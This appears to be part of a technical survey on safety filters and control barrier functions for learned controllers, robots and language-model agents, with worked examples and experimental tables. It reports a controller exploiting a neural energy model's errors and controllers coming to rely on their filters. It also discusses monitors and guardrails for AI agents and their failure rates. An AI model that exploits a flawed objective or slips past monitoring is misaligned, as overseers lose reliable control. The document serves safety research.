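where $u_{\text{fb}}$ is the fallback's command and $m$ is the safety margin, scaled so that it is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at the boundary. At the boundary the fallback has full control. The number $p$ sets how late the blending begins. Halfway to the boundary, the fallback's share $\lambda$ is 38% if $p=1$ but less than 1% if $p=10$. The algorithm learns $p$ along with the task.

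If the network changes its command by one unit, the applied command changes by $1-\lambda$. The learning signal therefore weakens near the boundary but disappears only when the fallback takes over completely. Random exploration shrinks by the same factor, which makes accidental violations less likely. The table compares AutoSafe with a hard switch to the same kind of fallback, with results averaged over five training runs.

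| Task | Return, hard switch | Return, AutoSafe | Violations, hard switch | Violations, AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 | 477.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −124.0 | −131.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 17.5 | 740.8 | 50 | 0 |
| Steering a four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 2,015.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The quadrotor had by far the largest gain. For the four-legged robot, the difference was small compared with the variation between runs, and the hard switch did slightly better on blood glucose. A barrier filter in the same comparison had violations in all four tasks, including more than 17,000 with the four-legged robot. A valid certificate with an accurate model would have prevented them, so these results are weak evidence of how well networks learn through a correct projection.

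AutoSafe loses pass-through because it blends in some of the fallback's command even when the network's command is admissible. It also needs a fallback that gives a sensible command in every state, including states far from the boundary.

### Tuning the controller and the filter together

Designers who control both parts can tune the filter along with the controller. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) does this to remove the traps in which a filtered robot can get stuck. It tunes the controller's gains, the filter's weights and $\alpha$ for linear machines with linear controllers.

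In each round, a program simulates 512 runs of the filtered system from random starting points. It computes how far the robot stays from its goal, differentiates that distance through the whole simulation and updates the parameters. A constraint on the updates ensures that the robot would still reach its goal without the filter, so the trained controller cannot depend on the filter for stability.

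Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that moves in a plane and is controlled by setting its velocity. Inside a round enclosure, the initial controller had a trap and an unstable balance point on the boundary, and training removed both. With one round obstacle, training turned the trap into an unstable balance point, which is the best possible result for this kind of controller. With five elliptical obstacles inside a rectangular area, training removed all three traps. Mestres and colleagues had shown that $\alpha$ does not affect where such points lie, so the change must come from the controller's gains and the filter's weights.

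The program merges all the obstacles into one smooth certificate to keep the calculation fast. This makes the safe set slightly smaller than necessary but does not weaken safety. After training, all the sampled runs reached the goal, although the method does not prove that every run will.

### Training on varied demonstrations

Some controllers learn from recorded human demonstrations without trying out their own commands, so they cannot practise with a filter in this way. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the demonstrations so that an override is less likely to put the robot in an unfamiliar state. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

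Huang and colleagues ran their tests on a real robot arm with two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. In every test, an obstacle blocked the direct path. Römer and colleagues' filter, which brakes along the planned path, would have kept the arm safe but prevented it from finishing the task. Huang and colleagues therefore used a barrier filter, which can push the arm to one side.

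Each network learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 additional ones, and only the kind of additional demonstration differed. One kind repeated the direct path. Another showed curved paths and paths offset to the left or right, with no obstacle present. The third showed several ways around an obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the filtered arm completed the task without a collision, for two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5.

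| Additional demonstrations | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Without the filter, the networks trained on direct paths collided in every run. With it, none of the networks had a collision, so the extra variety affected only whether the arm finished its task. With 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, networks trained on the two varied kinds still reached 50% and 60% on the sponge task. The benefit of varied demonstrations also carried over between tasks. A π0.5 network trained on ways around an obstacle only in the sponge task completed the drawer task safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% for one trained only on direct paths.

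Huang and colleagues explain these results with a short proof. If the mix of states in the varied demonstrations is closer to the mix the filtered robot will visit, adding them brings the whole training set closer too. The proof does not show which demonstrations meet this condition. That depends on the filter and the obstacles, so they advise varying the movements that a filter is likely to change. Developers do not need the filter during training, so the method is useful when somebody else will supply the filter.

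### A clean record can hide an unsafe controller

A filtered system that never fails may contain a controller that has learned nothing about safety. Suppose one network brakes fully when the car is 60 m from the wall, and another never brakes. With a least-restrictive filter, neither network crashes the car on a dry road. On the wet road from the earlier example, the first network still stops the car 10 m before the wall, but the second relies on the filter, which brakes too late to prevent a crash.

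A competent controller therefore provides a second layer of protection. If the network fails to brake in one approach out of 1,000, the filter fails in one out of 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in one approach out of 10 million. If the network always relies on the filter to brake, the car crashes in one approach out of 10,000. The failures are probably not independent if the network and the filter use the same camera.

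Wang argues that the usual measures, task reward and violations of the filtered system, give the controller credit for the filter's work. *Who Earns the Safety?* proposes three further measurements:

- Violation before and after filtering. In each step, a model predicts how far the proposed command would take the system outside its limits, and does the same for the applied command.
- The size of the corrections, recorded separately for each protective layer.
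- A test with a protective layer switched off.

Wang tried these on simulated heating systems, where a violation means a room is too warm or too cold. Each command passes through a barrier projection and then through a guard that keeps it similar to commands in past records. One small controller, built around a quantum circuit, had about 400 parameters. Training it with a budget for corrections reduced its average violation before filtering from 0.048 to 0.043, and the total size of the corrections from 0.33 to 0.26.

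The experiment does not show the masking effect very clearly. The effect appears in a simple rule-based controller, whose violation fell from 0.736 before filtering to 0.302 after it. But filtering increased the violation for all six learned controllers. The small quantum controller's rose from 0.043 to 0.305. The likely cause is the guard, which acts last and can undo the projection's corrections. Measuring only the filtered system would not have revealed this fault in the protective layers.

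The test removed the guard but left the projection in place, so it does not show how the controllers behave on their own. Without the guard, a controller trained to minimise the energy use predicted by a neural network used 2.6 million kWh, compared with about 590 kWh with the guard. It had found combinations of settings for which the network's prediction was badly wrong.

Measuring the violation one step ahead can also miss commands that make a later failure unavoidable. Counting how often the monitor rejects a proposed command avoids this problem.

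Even this count covers only states that the filtered system visits. Engineers have to switch the whole filter off to find out what the controller does alone, either in a simulation or wherever failures do little damage. Huang and colleagues did so with π0.5 on the sponge task. The network trained on varied paths avoided a collision in 80% of runs, and the network that had seen ways around obstacles did so in 65%. With obstacles unlike those in training, the figures fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter on, all four figures were 100%.

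### Reliance on the filter and the cost of avoiding it

Training with a filter can make a controller rely on it, because of the flat rewards described earlier. If the car should reach a loading dock as quickly as possible, the best safe behaviour is to brake at the last moment. A least-restrictive filter already does this, so the network gains no reward by learning to brake itself. But if the filter's corrections interfere with the task, the network loses reward with every override and learns to avoid overrides. In the AutoSafe experiments on a real cart and pole, the fallback's share of control fell during training.

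Wu and colleagues suggest that their players learned to avoid unnecessary overrides in the same way. But neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested their finished controllers with the filter switched off, so it is unclear how much these controllers depend on the filter.

Training without a filter avoids this dependence, but the controller must then learn about danger from failures or penalties. In the AutoSafe comparison, the same learning algorithm without any protection averaged 74 violations with the cart and pole and more than 2,400 with the quadrotor. Violations in a simulation waste only computing time, but each one on a real machine could require a repair. The controller may also perform poorly if a filter is added later, as the players in the robot game did.

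Developers can train with the filter, penalise its corrections so that the network learns to propose admissible commands, and switch the filter off in some simulated tests. The penalty may reduce performance slightly, which is a reasonable trade-off if the filter's model or sensors might be wrong.

The controller can also be retrained without changing the filter, which makes retraining less work. Zhang and colleagues kept a finished filter fixed and trained a new controller through it. The new controller scored 18.5 on the circling task, close to the 19.2 of the controller trained together with the filter, and all its runs were safe. If the filter is replaced with a stricter one, it may reject commands that the existing controller proposes, so the controller may need retraining to perform well, though not to stay safe.

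An operator who buys a finished controller usually cannot retrain it. But the operator can record every command before and after it passes through the filter, and see how often the machine's safety depended on a correction.

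## What survives when the certificate is learned or the model is wrong?

A safety filter's proof depends on the certificate and the model of the machine, but not on the controller. Many machines are too complicated for a certificate to be worked out by hand or on a grid, so researchers train a second neural network as the certificate. If that network is wrong about a state, the filter can pass a command that makes a crash unavoidable.

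### Training a network as a certificate

A *neural control barrier function* is a network that takes the state $x$ and outputs a number $h_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. A training program samples many states and adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, which is a sum of penalties. So, Serlin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, describe the usual penalties. With $h_\theta\ge0$ meaning safe, and $[z]_+$ standing for the larger of $z$ and 0, they are:

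- $[h_\theta(x)+\epsilon]_+$ in failure states, which is zero only if the output is at most $-\epsilon$, a small negative number.
- $[-h_\theta(x)]_+$ in states labelled safe, which is zero only if the output is not negative.
- $[-\dot h_\theta(x)-\alpha h_\theta(x)]_+$ in all sampled states, which is zero only if a chosen policy satisfies the barrier condition there.

So and colleagues show that without the penalty for safe states, a network can reach zero loss while certifying no state as safe. They take a Lyapunov function that decreases quickly towards a target state, reverse its sign and subtract a tiny constant. The resulting function is negative everywhere, so its safe set is empty. For any finite sample that excludes the target state, a small enough constant still gives zero loss.

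But someone has to label the safe states. If they label states as safe from which a crash is unavoidable, no function can bring all the penalties to zero, and the trained function typically violates part of the barrier condition. If they label too few states as safe, the certified set may be small. Reachability analysis would give the right labels, but it would also give a certificate, so training one would be unnecessary.

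Even zero loss does not prove that the certificate is correct between samples. Suppose the program samples the car's safe set at speeds of 2, 12 and 22 m/s, and the network learns a stopping-distance curve made of the tangent lines to the true curve, $v^2/10$, at these speeds. Its values and slopes are correct at every sample, so the loss is zero. But at 17 m/s, the learned stopping distance is 26.4 m, while the car needs 28.9 m. A car travelling at 17 m/s, 26.4 m from the wall, has a certificate value of zero, which counts as safe, but it will hit the wall at 5 m/s even with full braking.

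For the car, denser sampling almost removes the problem. With samples 1 m/s apart, the largest error of this kind is 2.5 cm. But a machine with 16 state variables would need $10^{16}$ samples to cover just ten values of each variable.

### Learning from a policy that already works

So and colleagues avoid the labels by starting from a known policy $\pi$. Let $g(x)$ be the margin function from reachability analysis, which is negative exactly in the failure set. Their certificate is the worst margin the machine will ever have if it follows $\pi$ from now on:

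$$V^\pi(x_0)=\inf_{t\ge0}\,g(x_t^\pi).$$

For the car and a policy that always brakes at 2 m/s², this function is $d-v^2/4$. For any policy, the function is a valid barrier certificate wherever it is smooth. It is negative in every failure state, because the worst future margin cannot exceed the present one. It also never decreases while the machine follows $\pi$, because the future from a later state is part of the future from an earlier one. The policy's command therefore satisfies the barrier condition for every $\alpha$.

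This is the reachability value function with an available policy $\pi$ in place of the best one. The filter can protect any other nominal controller, and its safe set contains every state from which $\pi$ itself is safe.

To train the network, a program simulates $\pi$ from many starting states and records the worst margin up to time $T$ and the state at time $T$. The network's output at the starting state should equal the smaller of the recorded margin and its own output at the final state. However, a network that outputs the same very low number everywhere also meets this requirement. To rule this out, So and colleagues give the distant future less weight at first and gradually remove this discount during training.

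Because a policy that brakes gently gives a small safe set, So and colleagues repeat the process with the filtered controller as the new policy. Suppose the car is 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s. The original policy brakes at 2 m/s², which would take the car 40 m past the wall, so the certificate is −40. With $\alpha=1$, the filter built from this certificate requires 6 m/s² of braking. The car brakes as hard as it can, then eases off later and overshoots by only a few centimetres. The second round can learn from this much better policy. The researchers do not prove that the safe set grows, but in their tests a few rounds were enough.

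So and colleagues tested their method on a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables, using a nominal controller that dives nose-first into the ground. In the slice of the state space they plotted, their filter kept the aircraft safe from a much larger region of starting states than the other methods did. With two simulated quadcopters and a moving obstacle, two rounds brought the share of unsafe starting states close to zero, 90% below the next best method. They state that they cannot claim any safety guarantee without verifying the trained network. The theorem covers the exact $V^\pi$, and the network only approximates it.

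### Computing the certificate while the machine runs

*Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) computes the certificate without a neural network. In every control cycle, the filter simulates $\pi$ from the current state for $T$ seconds and takes the worst margin as the certificate's value. It then differentiates the simulation to obtain the gradient and solves the usual quadratic program. If the machine, its limits or the obstacles change, engineers replace the model instead of retraining a network.

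The simulation must run long enough to include the worst moment. With full braking as the policy and a horizon of three seconds, a car that starts 37.5 m from the wall at 20 m/s reaches the wall at 5 m/s just as the simulation ends. The margin never becomes negative during the simulation, so the filter treats the starting state as safe. A predictive filter with the same horizon would reject that state, because the plan does not end in a terminal safe set. Knoedler and colleagues prove that their certificate is valid if the worst moment always falls within the horizon. On a simulated Segway, a horizon of 5 seconds was too short, while 10 seconds gave almost the same safe set as 30.

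The gradient can also be badly wrong if the simulation advances in steps and the filter picks the worst one, because small changes in speed do not change which step is worst. To avoid this, Knoedler and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the simulated margins and find its minimum between the steps.

The filter accounts for disturbances by repeating the simulation with many random disturbances, including extreme values, and keeping the worst result. This protects against the disturbances it has sampled but not necessarily against others. Knoedler and colleagues leave a full analysis of the approximation to future work.

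In tests on a small drone, the filter used a crude model and treated the model's error as a disturbance of the acceleration. It ran 100 times a second on a laptop with 64 sampled disturbances. The drone never collided on six random flights past an obstacle, whereas a version that ignored the model's error collided every time. In simulated races with a one-fifth-scale car, the unprotected controller crashed in 80% of runs. The crash rate was 15% with a hand-made certificate, 12% with a policy certificate that ignored disturbances and 9% with one that sampled them. Even the hand-made certificate therefore gave most of the improvement.

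### From a trained network to a proof

An exact check of a trained certificate uses the structure of *ReLU* networks, whose neurons output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. The network is linear wherever the same neurons output zero, so it divides the state space into regions with a constant gradient in each.

The straight-line certificate for the car has this structure. Between 7 and 17 m/s, the certificate's stopping distance rises by 2.4 m for each additional m/s, so a car on the boundary needs to brake at $v/2.4$. A verifier only has to check the ends of the region. At 17 m/s the required braking is 7.1 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver, so the verifier rejects the certificate and returns this state as a counterexample. Many training programs add such counterexamples to their samples and keep training until the network passes or time runs out.

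For larger problems, a verifier can encode the conditions as a logical formula for an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a mix of logic and arithmetic. Other tools calculate upper and lower bounds for a whole region at once. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) takes this approach, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on a widely used tool of this kind. All these proofs assume the model of the machine is correct.

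Whether the check finishes can depend on the size of the network. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, trained certificates for a satellite that approaches another in orbit. The state has three variables for relative position and three for relative velocity. The table shows the result of an existing exact verifier and, in the last column, how many test runs triggered a warning from the run-time monitor described below.

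| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Exact verification | Time | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | valid | 50 s | 0 of 323 |
| 4 × 8 | valid | 253 s | 0 of 323 |
| 8 × 16 | no result | over 2 hours | 164 |
| 16 × 16 | invalid | 6 s | 181 of 323 |

The largest certificate that passed has only 32 hidden neurons. The verifier rejected the largest network quickly because one counterexample is enough.

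#### Lipschitz bounds

A simpler method checks the barrier condition on a grid of states and uses a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, which limits how fast the condition can change between states. If the condition holds at a grid point by a margin of $c$, it also holds everywhere within a distance of $c/L$. The method works for any kind of network, as long as someone can prove the value of $L$. But Henzinger and colleagues point out that the grid needs about $(L/c)^n$ points for $n$ state variables, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. If $L/c$ is 100, checking the satellite's grid would take over 11 days at a million points per second.

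A car that is farther from the wall and slower than another is never in more danger, so a single test of the nearest and fastest state in a cell shows whether full braking is safe throughout the cell. Systems that preserve an order in this way are called *monotone*, and *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) is based on this property.

#### Statistical bounds

Testing can put an upper bound on the probability of failure without a proof for every state. If $n$ independent runs produce no failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A thousand runs without a failure give a bound of about 0.3%, regardless of how many state variables the machine has.

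This bound holds only for runs like those in the test, with the same nominal controller. A new controller may steer the machine to states that the old one never visited, and an attacker would look for such states. With a statistical guarantee, the filter therefore loses its main attraction, which is that it can be used with any controller. Sampling individual states instead of runs does not solve this, because a filtered machine may spend much of its time near the boundary, a tiny part of the state space.

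#### Checking only the states ahead

A machine visits few of its possible states, so Henzinger and colleagues verify the certificate during operation, in the region just ahead. In each cycle, their monitor computes an enclosure of all the states the machine could reach within a given time under any permitted command. If this enclosure touches the unsafe set, the monitor checks the certificate's boundary inside the enclosure, one linear region at a time. If a check fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

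Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor never gives a false all-clear if the enclosure contains every reachable state, the local verifier is correct and each check finishes within a control cycle. They report an average of less than 16 ms per check, well below the 100 ms cycle, but the proof applies only if the slowest check also finishes within the cycle.

The monitor finds more faults when it looks farther ahead. For the invalid 16 × 16 network, it warned in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead, the setting used in the table. It also found faults in the 8 × 16 network, for which the exact verifier had run out of time. However, a warning does not restore safety, since the fail-safe needs its own proof, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that it may act too late if the satellite is already close to the boundary.

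#### A neural filter for one vehicle

*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) uses a formula as the certificate and a neural network to compute the correction. It uses the *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats a car as a bicycle whose front wheel can change its angle instantly. The failure set is a disc around a fixed obstacle, and the state consists of the distance to the obstacle, the direction of travel relative to it and the speed.

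The formula requires more distance when the car points at the obstacle. With the paper's settings, the car may come as close as 4 m when it faces directly away but must stay at least 7.7 m away when it faces the obstacle. A program first verifies that every state meeting this distance requirement has a safe steering angle. It then builds the network from straight-line pieces that stay within the safe angles, so there is no training error to check. The filter leaves safe steering angles unchanged and never alters the speed.

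Ferlez and colleagues tested the filter in the driving simulator CARLA with three controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Each drove 200 times along a road with pedestrians standing on it.

| How the controller was trained | Runs with a collision, no filter | Runs with a collision, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Without obstacles | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| With obstacles, without the filter | 8.5% | 0% |
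| With obstacles and the filter | 44% | 0% |

The proof rules out collisions, but one run in the first row ended in a collision. Ferlez and colleagues attribute it to the difference between the bicycle model and CARLA's more realistic cars. The 4 m radius already included some margin for such errors, because a collision was possible only at 2.3 m or less.

The third row is direct evidence that a controller can come to rely on its filter. When the filter was removed, this controller collided about five times as often as the one trained without it. Training with the filter also increased the share of runs in which the car hit the kerb from 8% to 30%, because the failure set did not include kerbs.

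### Filters without equations

When nobody has equations for a machine, a network can learn from recorded or simulated experience which commands are dangerous. A *safety critic* $Q_{\text{safe}}(x,u)$ estimates the worst future margin if the machine carries out $u$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. In the ideal case it satisfies

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(x,u)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u'}Q_{\text{safe}}(x',u')\Big\},$$

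where $x'$ is the state that follows. This is the reachability recursion with the command as an additional input. Training needs only examples of a state, a command, the margin and the next state. The filter passes a command if its estimate is above a threshold and otherwise applies the command with the highest estimate.

The filter doesn't need to predict the next state, because the critic has learned the consequences of each command. But small errors matter when the value is near zero. For the car at 42 m and 20 m/s, with ten control cycles a second, the correct value is 0 for holding the speed and −0.8 m for accelerating at 2 m/s². If the critic overestimates by 1 m, the filter lets the car accelerate, and the car hits the wall at about 3 m/s. The recursion can spread such errors, because taking the maximum tends to select commands that the network overrates. A higher threshold gives some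 protection, but without a bound on the error, nobody knows how high it must be.

Learned filters can run on legged robots, which have far too many joints for grid methods. The robots that Wu and colleagues trained with a learned filter still broke the safety rules in 12.1% of their attack-and-defence games, whereas a valid filter guarantees no violations against the opponents it accounts for.

Knoedler and colleagues discuss another filter for four-legged robots, by A. Lin, S. Peng and S. Bansal. Its value network takes the obstacles and the size of the disturbances as inputs, so engineers can change both without retraining it. Knoedler and colleagues object that adding these inputs requires more training data and makes it harder to judge how accurate the network is.

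#### Working from camera images

Some failures are hard to describe with a distance or an angle. To stop a robot from spilling a drink, engineers would need to measure and model the liquid. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that works from camera images instead. It uses a *world model*, a pair of networks trained on recordings of the robot. One network, the encoder, compresses the images and other sensor readings into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and the other predicts how a command will change that state.

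A classifier then learns from labelled examples which latent states are failures. Finally, reachability analysis estimates which latent states still allow the robot to avoid failure, using the world model's predictions in place of a simulator. At run time, the filter can protect the robot from unsafe commands from any task policy.

The failure set can be specified while the robot is operating. The filter in *AnySafe* (2025) accepts an image of what the robot should avoid and treats latent states similar to that image as failures. A calibrated threshold determines how similar they have to be.

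The analysis's results apply only to the latent states. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) stresses that a certificate for these states does not automatically certify the real machine. Each network adds its own errors, and the filter can distinguish only situations that the encoder maps to different latent states.

Suppose a wet road and a dry one produce the same latent state. At 20 m/s the car needs 50 m to stop on the wet road and 40 m on the dry one. The filter has to choose one braking point for both, so it either brakes 10 m too early on dry roads or lets the car crash on wet ones. Better reachability analysis can't help, because the latent state doesn't distinguish the two roads. Developers can add the safety labels to the world model's training so that the encoder keeps more of the relevant details, or train a separate encoder on the labels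 alone.

### A correct certificate in an imperfect world

Even a proven certificate needs extra margins for winds, sensor errors and delays. For disturbances, the filter can use a *robust* barrier condition. Let $w$ be a disturbance from a set $W$ of possible ones. The filter accepts a command only if

$$\min_{w\in W}\ \big[a(x,w)+b(x,w)\,u\big]\ \ge\ -\alpha h(x).$$

The same command must work for every disturbance, because the filter chooses it before it knows which one will occur. (Knoedler and colleagues write a weaker condition in which the command may depend on the disturbance. The two agree if the disturbance simply adds to the motion.) If an unknown acceleration of up to $\bar w$ adds to the car's own, the condition becomes

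$$a+b\,u-|b|\,\bar w\ \ge\ -\alpha h.$$

The certificate must change too. If a slope or a tailwind can accelerate the car forward by up to 0.5 m/s², full braking slows it by only 4.5 m/s² in the worst case, so the certificate becomes $h=d-v^2/9$ instead of $d-v^2/10$. At 50 m and 20 m/s, this lowers $h$ from 10 to 5.6 m. With $\alpha=1$, the filter requires braking at 3.75 m/s², compared with 2.5 m/s² without the disturbance.

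When sensors have errors, the filter must choose a command that works for every state consistent with the measurement. Suppose the car is measured at 50 m from the wall and 20 m/s. If it may be 3 m closer and 1 m/s faster, the filter must plan for 47 m and 21 m/s. For a known delay, the filter first predicts where the machine will be when the command takes effect. If the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and the car coasts until then, it will be 46 m from the wall. A filter that ignored this delay and ordered full braking at 40 m would let the car hit the wall at 6.3 m/s.

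The table shows the effect of each problem on the car at 20 m/s.

| What the filter allows for | Full braking needed from | Braking demanded at 50 m, with $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| Unknown push of up to 0.5 m/s² | 44.4 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| Distance 3 m and speed 1 m/s worse than measured | 47.1 m | 4.3 m/s² |
| Delay of 0.2 s | 44 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| All three | 56.7 m | 5 m/s², without a guarantee |

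With all three errors, the filter can no longer guarantee at 50 m that the car will stop in time. The car would probably still stop in time, since all the errors would have to take their worst values together for it not to.

Sampling also requires a margin, because the computer holds each command until the next cycle. One approach is to bound how much $\dot h+\alpha h$ can fall before then. For the car at up to about 20 m/s, with commands between −5 and +3 m/s² and $\alpha=1$, this quantity can fall by about 3.7 m/s in a tenth of a second. If the filter adds this amount to the condition, the required braking at 50 m rises from 2.5 to 3.4 m/s². The margin also moves the boundary, because full braking only holds $h$ constant and so meets the stricter condition only if $h$ is at least 3.7 m.

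This is much more caution than the car needs, since the discrete-time barrier condition requires only 2.48 m/s². The cruder margin is useful when predicting the state at the end of each cycle takes too long.

### When the filter has to relax a constraint

If a disturbance is larger than the designers assumed, or the certificate ignores the machine's limits, the filter may find no admissible command. A slack variable $\delta$ lets it continue with the weaker condition

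$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\alpha h-\delta .$$

How much of the guarantee remains depends on how large the slack $\delta$ can get. If $\delta$ never exceeds $\bar\delta$, then $h$ cannot fall from a safe value to below $-\bar\delta/\alpha$. A disturbance that the filter ignores has the same effect as slack. Suppose a velocity-controlled robot must not cross a line, and a draught pushes it towards the line at 0.1 m/s. The robot can end up to 10 cm over the line with $\alpha=1$, but only 2.5 cm over with $\alpha=4$. Alan and colleagues call this weaker guarantee *input-to-state safety*. With $\alpha=1$, designers can compensate by moving the line back 10 cm.

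Unlimited slack gives no such bound. When the car is 35 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, the relaxed program has a solution, but the car still crashes.

Slack can also weaken the guarantee even when the filter could satisfy the ordinary condition without it. At 50 m, the network's command of +1 m/s² has to change by 3.5 m/s² to satisfy that condition. A filter that minimises $\tfrac12(u-u_{\text{nom}})^2+\tfrac12\delta^2$ changes the command by only 3.3 m/s² and makes up the difference with slack. A heavier weight on $\delta^2$ shrinks this violation but does not remove it. A penalty proportional to $\delta$ removes it if the weight is large enough, in this case at least 0.875.

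Wabersich and Zeilinger avoid the trade-off by solving two problems in each cycle. Their filter first finds the plan with the smallest total constraint violation, $P(x)$. It then finds the smallest change to the nominal command that keeps the total violation no larger than $P(x)$. $P$ is zero on a safe set and positive outside it. They proved that the filter drives $P$ back towards zero after a disturbance, as long as the state stays in a region where recovery is possible.

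Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks*, replaced the first problem with a network that estimates $P$. If the estimate is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, then

$$P(x_{k+1})-P(x_k)\ \le\ -\gamma(r_k)+4\epsilon,$$

where $r_k$ is the distance from the safe set and $\gamma$ is an increasing function that starts at zero. Far from the safe set, $\gamma(r_k)$ exceeds $4\epsilon$ and the violation shrinks. Close to it, the network's error can cancel the progress. For small enough errors, the machine therefore returns to a neighbourhood of the safe set instead of the set itself. If the designers have tightened the constraints enough, this neighbourhood still lies within the original limits.

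Didier and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with four state variables that starts outside its lane. They trained the network for about four hours on 10.9 million examples. The exact method took 177 ms on average, too long for the car's 50 ms cycle, while the learned versions took 3 to 5 ms. The fastest version uses a hand-tuned rule for how quickly the violation must shrink. It interferes less but can no longer guarantee that the filter always finds a command.

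The trained network brought the car back within its limits, but earlier versions with larger errors left it outside. Didier and colleagues measured the average error on the training examples, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error in any state. The trained network therefore needs the same kind of verification as any other learned certificate.

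## Can language models and robot foundation models be filtered in this way?

If a language model's output becomes an ordinary command, such as a speed or a steering angle, the safety filter does not have to change, because the model is a black box and the safety theorem covers any command it produces. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, uses a barrier filter to adjust the model's commands before the machine carries them out.

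A *language model* is a neural network that takes a text as input and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Most language models do not control a machine. An *agent* is a language model whose outputs trigger actions, such as clicking a button in an online shop. Most robot foundation models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), such as the two that Huang and colleagues filtered. Any of these can be the nominal controller, but the other parts of the filter are then different.

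| Part | Text generator | Agent | Robot with a VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The text so far, or the network's *activations* (the numbers it computes internally) | The world, as far as the agent's observations reveal it | Positions of the robot and nearby objects |
| Command | The next token, or a change to the activations | A complete message or click | A movement of the arm |
| Failure set | Texts that a classifier rates as harmful | Bad outcomes, such as overspending | Collisions |
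| Fallback | Stopping | Refusing, or a learned recovery policy | Often none, since the filter adjusts the movement |

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual *guardrail* for language models as a component that either accepts an output or blocks it. This is a switching filter whose fallback is to do nothing, so it can guarantee safety only in states where doing nothing is safe. A chatbot can always decline to explain how to build a bomb, but an agent that refuses to steer a moving car may cause a crash.

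### Recovery instead of refusal

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a filter called ReGuard that replaces an agent's risky action with a safer one. They define failure by what happens in the world, not by what the agent writes. Let $s$ be the true state of the world and $g(s)$ its margin, for example the money left in a budget. The agent never observes $s$ directly, so the filter works with a latent state $z$, which encodes the agent's recent observations and actions. The *latent safe set* contains every $z$ from which some policy can avoid failure forever. It consists of the latent states with $V(z)\ge0$, where

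$$V(z_0)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge0}\ g(s_t).$$

This is the reachability value function, computed from the agent's view of the world. The definition assumes that each latent state corresponds to one state of the world. If several states of the world fit the same observations, all of them have to be safe.

ReGuard is a version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, that Pandya and colleagues retrained by reinforcement learning in simulators. They treat the network's output for each token as a safety value instead of a probability. For an action $a$ that leads to $s'$ and $z'$, training aims at

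$$Q(z,a)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s')+\gamma\min\Big\{g(s'),\ \max_{a'}Q(z',a')\Big\}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below one, which makes the repeated updates converge. At run time, ReGuard leaves an action unchanged if its value is positive and otherwise substitutes one from its own recovery policy. It therefore has pass-through, but it does not search for a safe action close to the original.

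Maximising safety alone can produce gibberish. Training therefore uses only tokens that are likely under the original model, and when ReGuard has to generate whole sentences, it combines its safety values with the original model's scores.

In the first test, an agent steers a simulated car past two round obstacles. The car travels at a constant 10 m/s and cannot stop. Every half second, the agent reads a description of the car's surroundings and chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. The table shows how several recovery policies performed when they steered the whole way.

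| Recovery policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with direct access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained to copy that policy's answers | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's judgement of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Three other general-purpose models reached the goal in 22 to 23% of runs. None of these models was trained for the task, and GPT-5 had little time to reason, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a newer model could do.

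ReGuard's monitor is less reliable than its steering. It flagged only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's own recovery policy failed, and would have let the other 44% through. The safety theorem does not apply here because it requires every accepted action to leave the system in a state where the fallback works. Pandya and colleagues state that they offer no formal guarantee.

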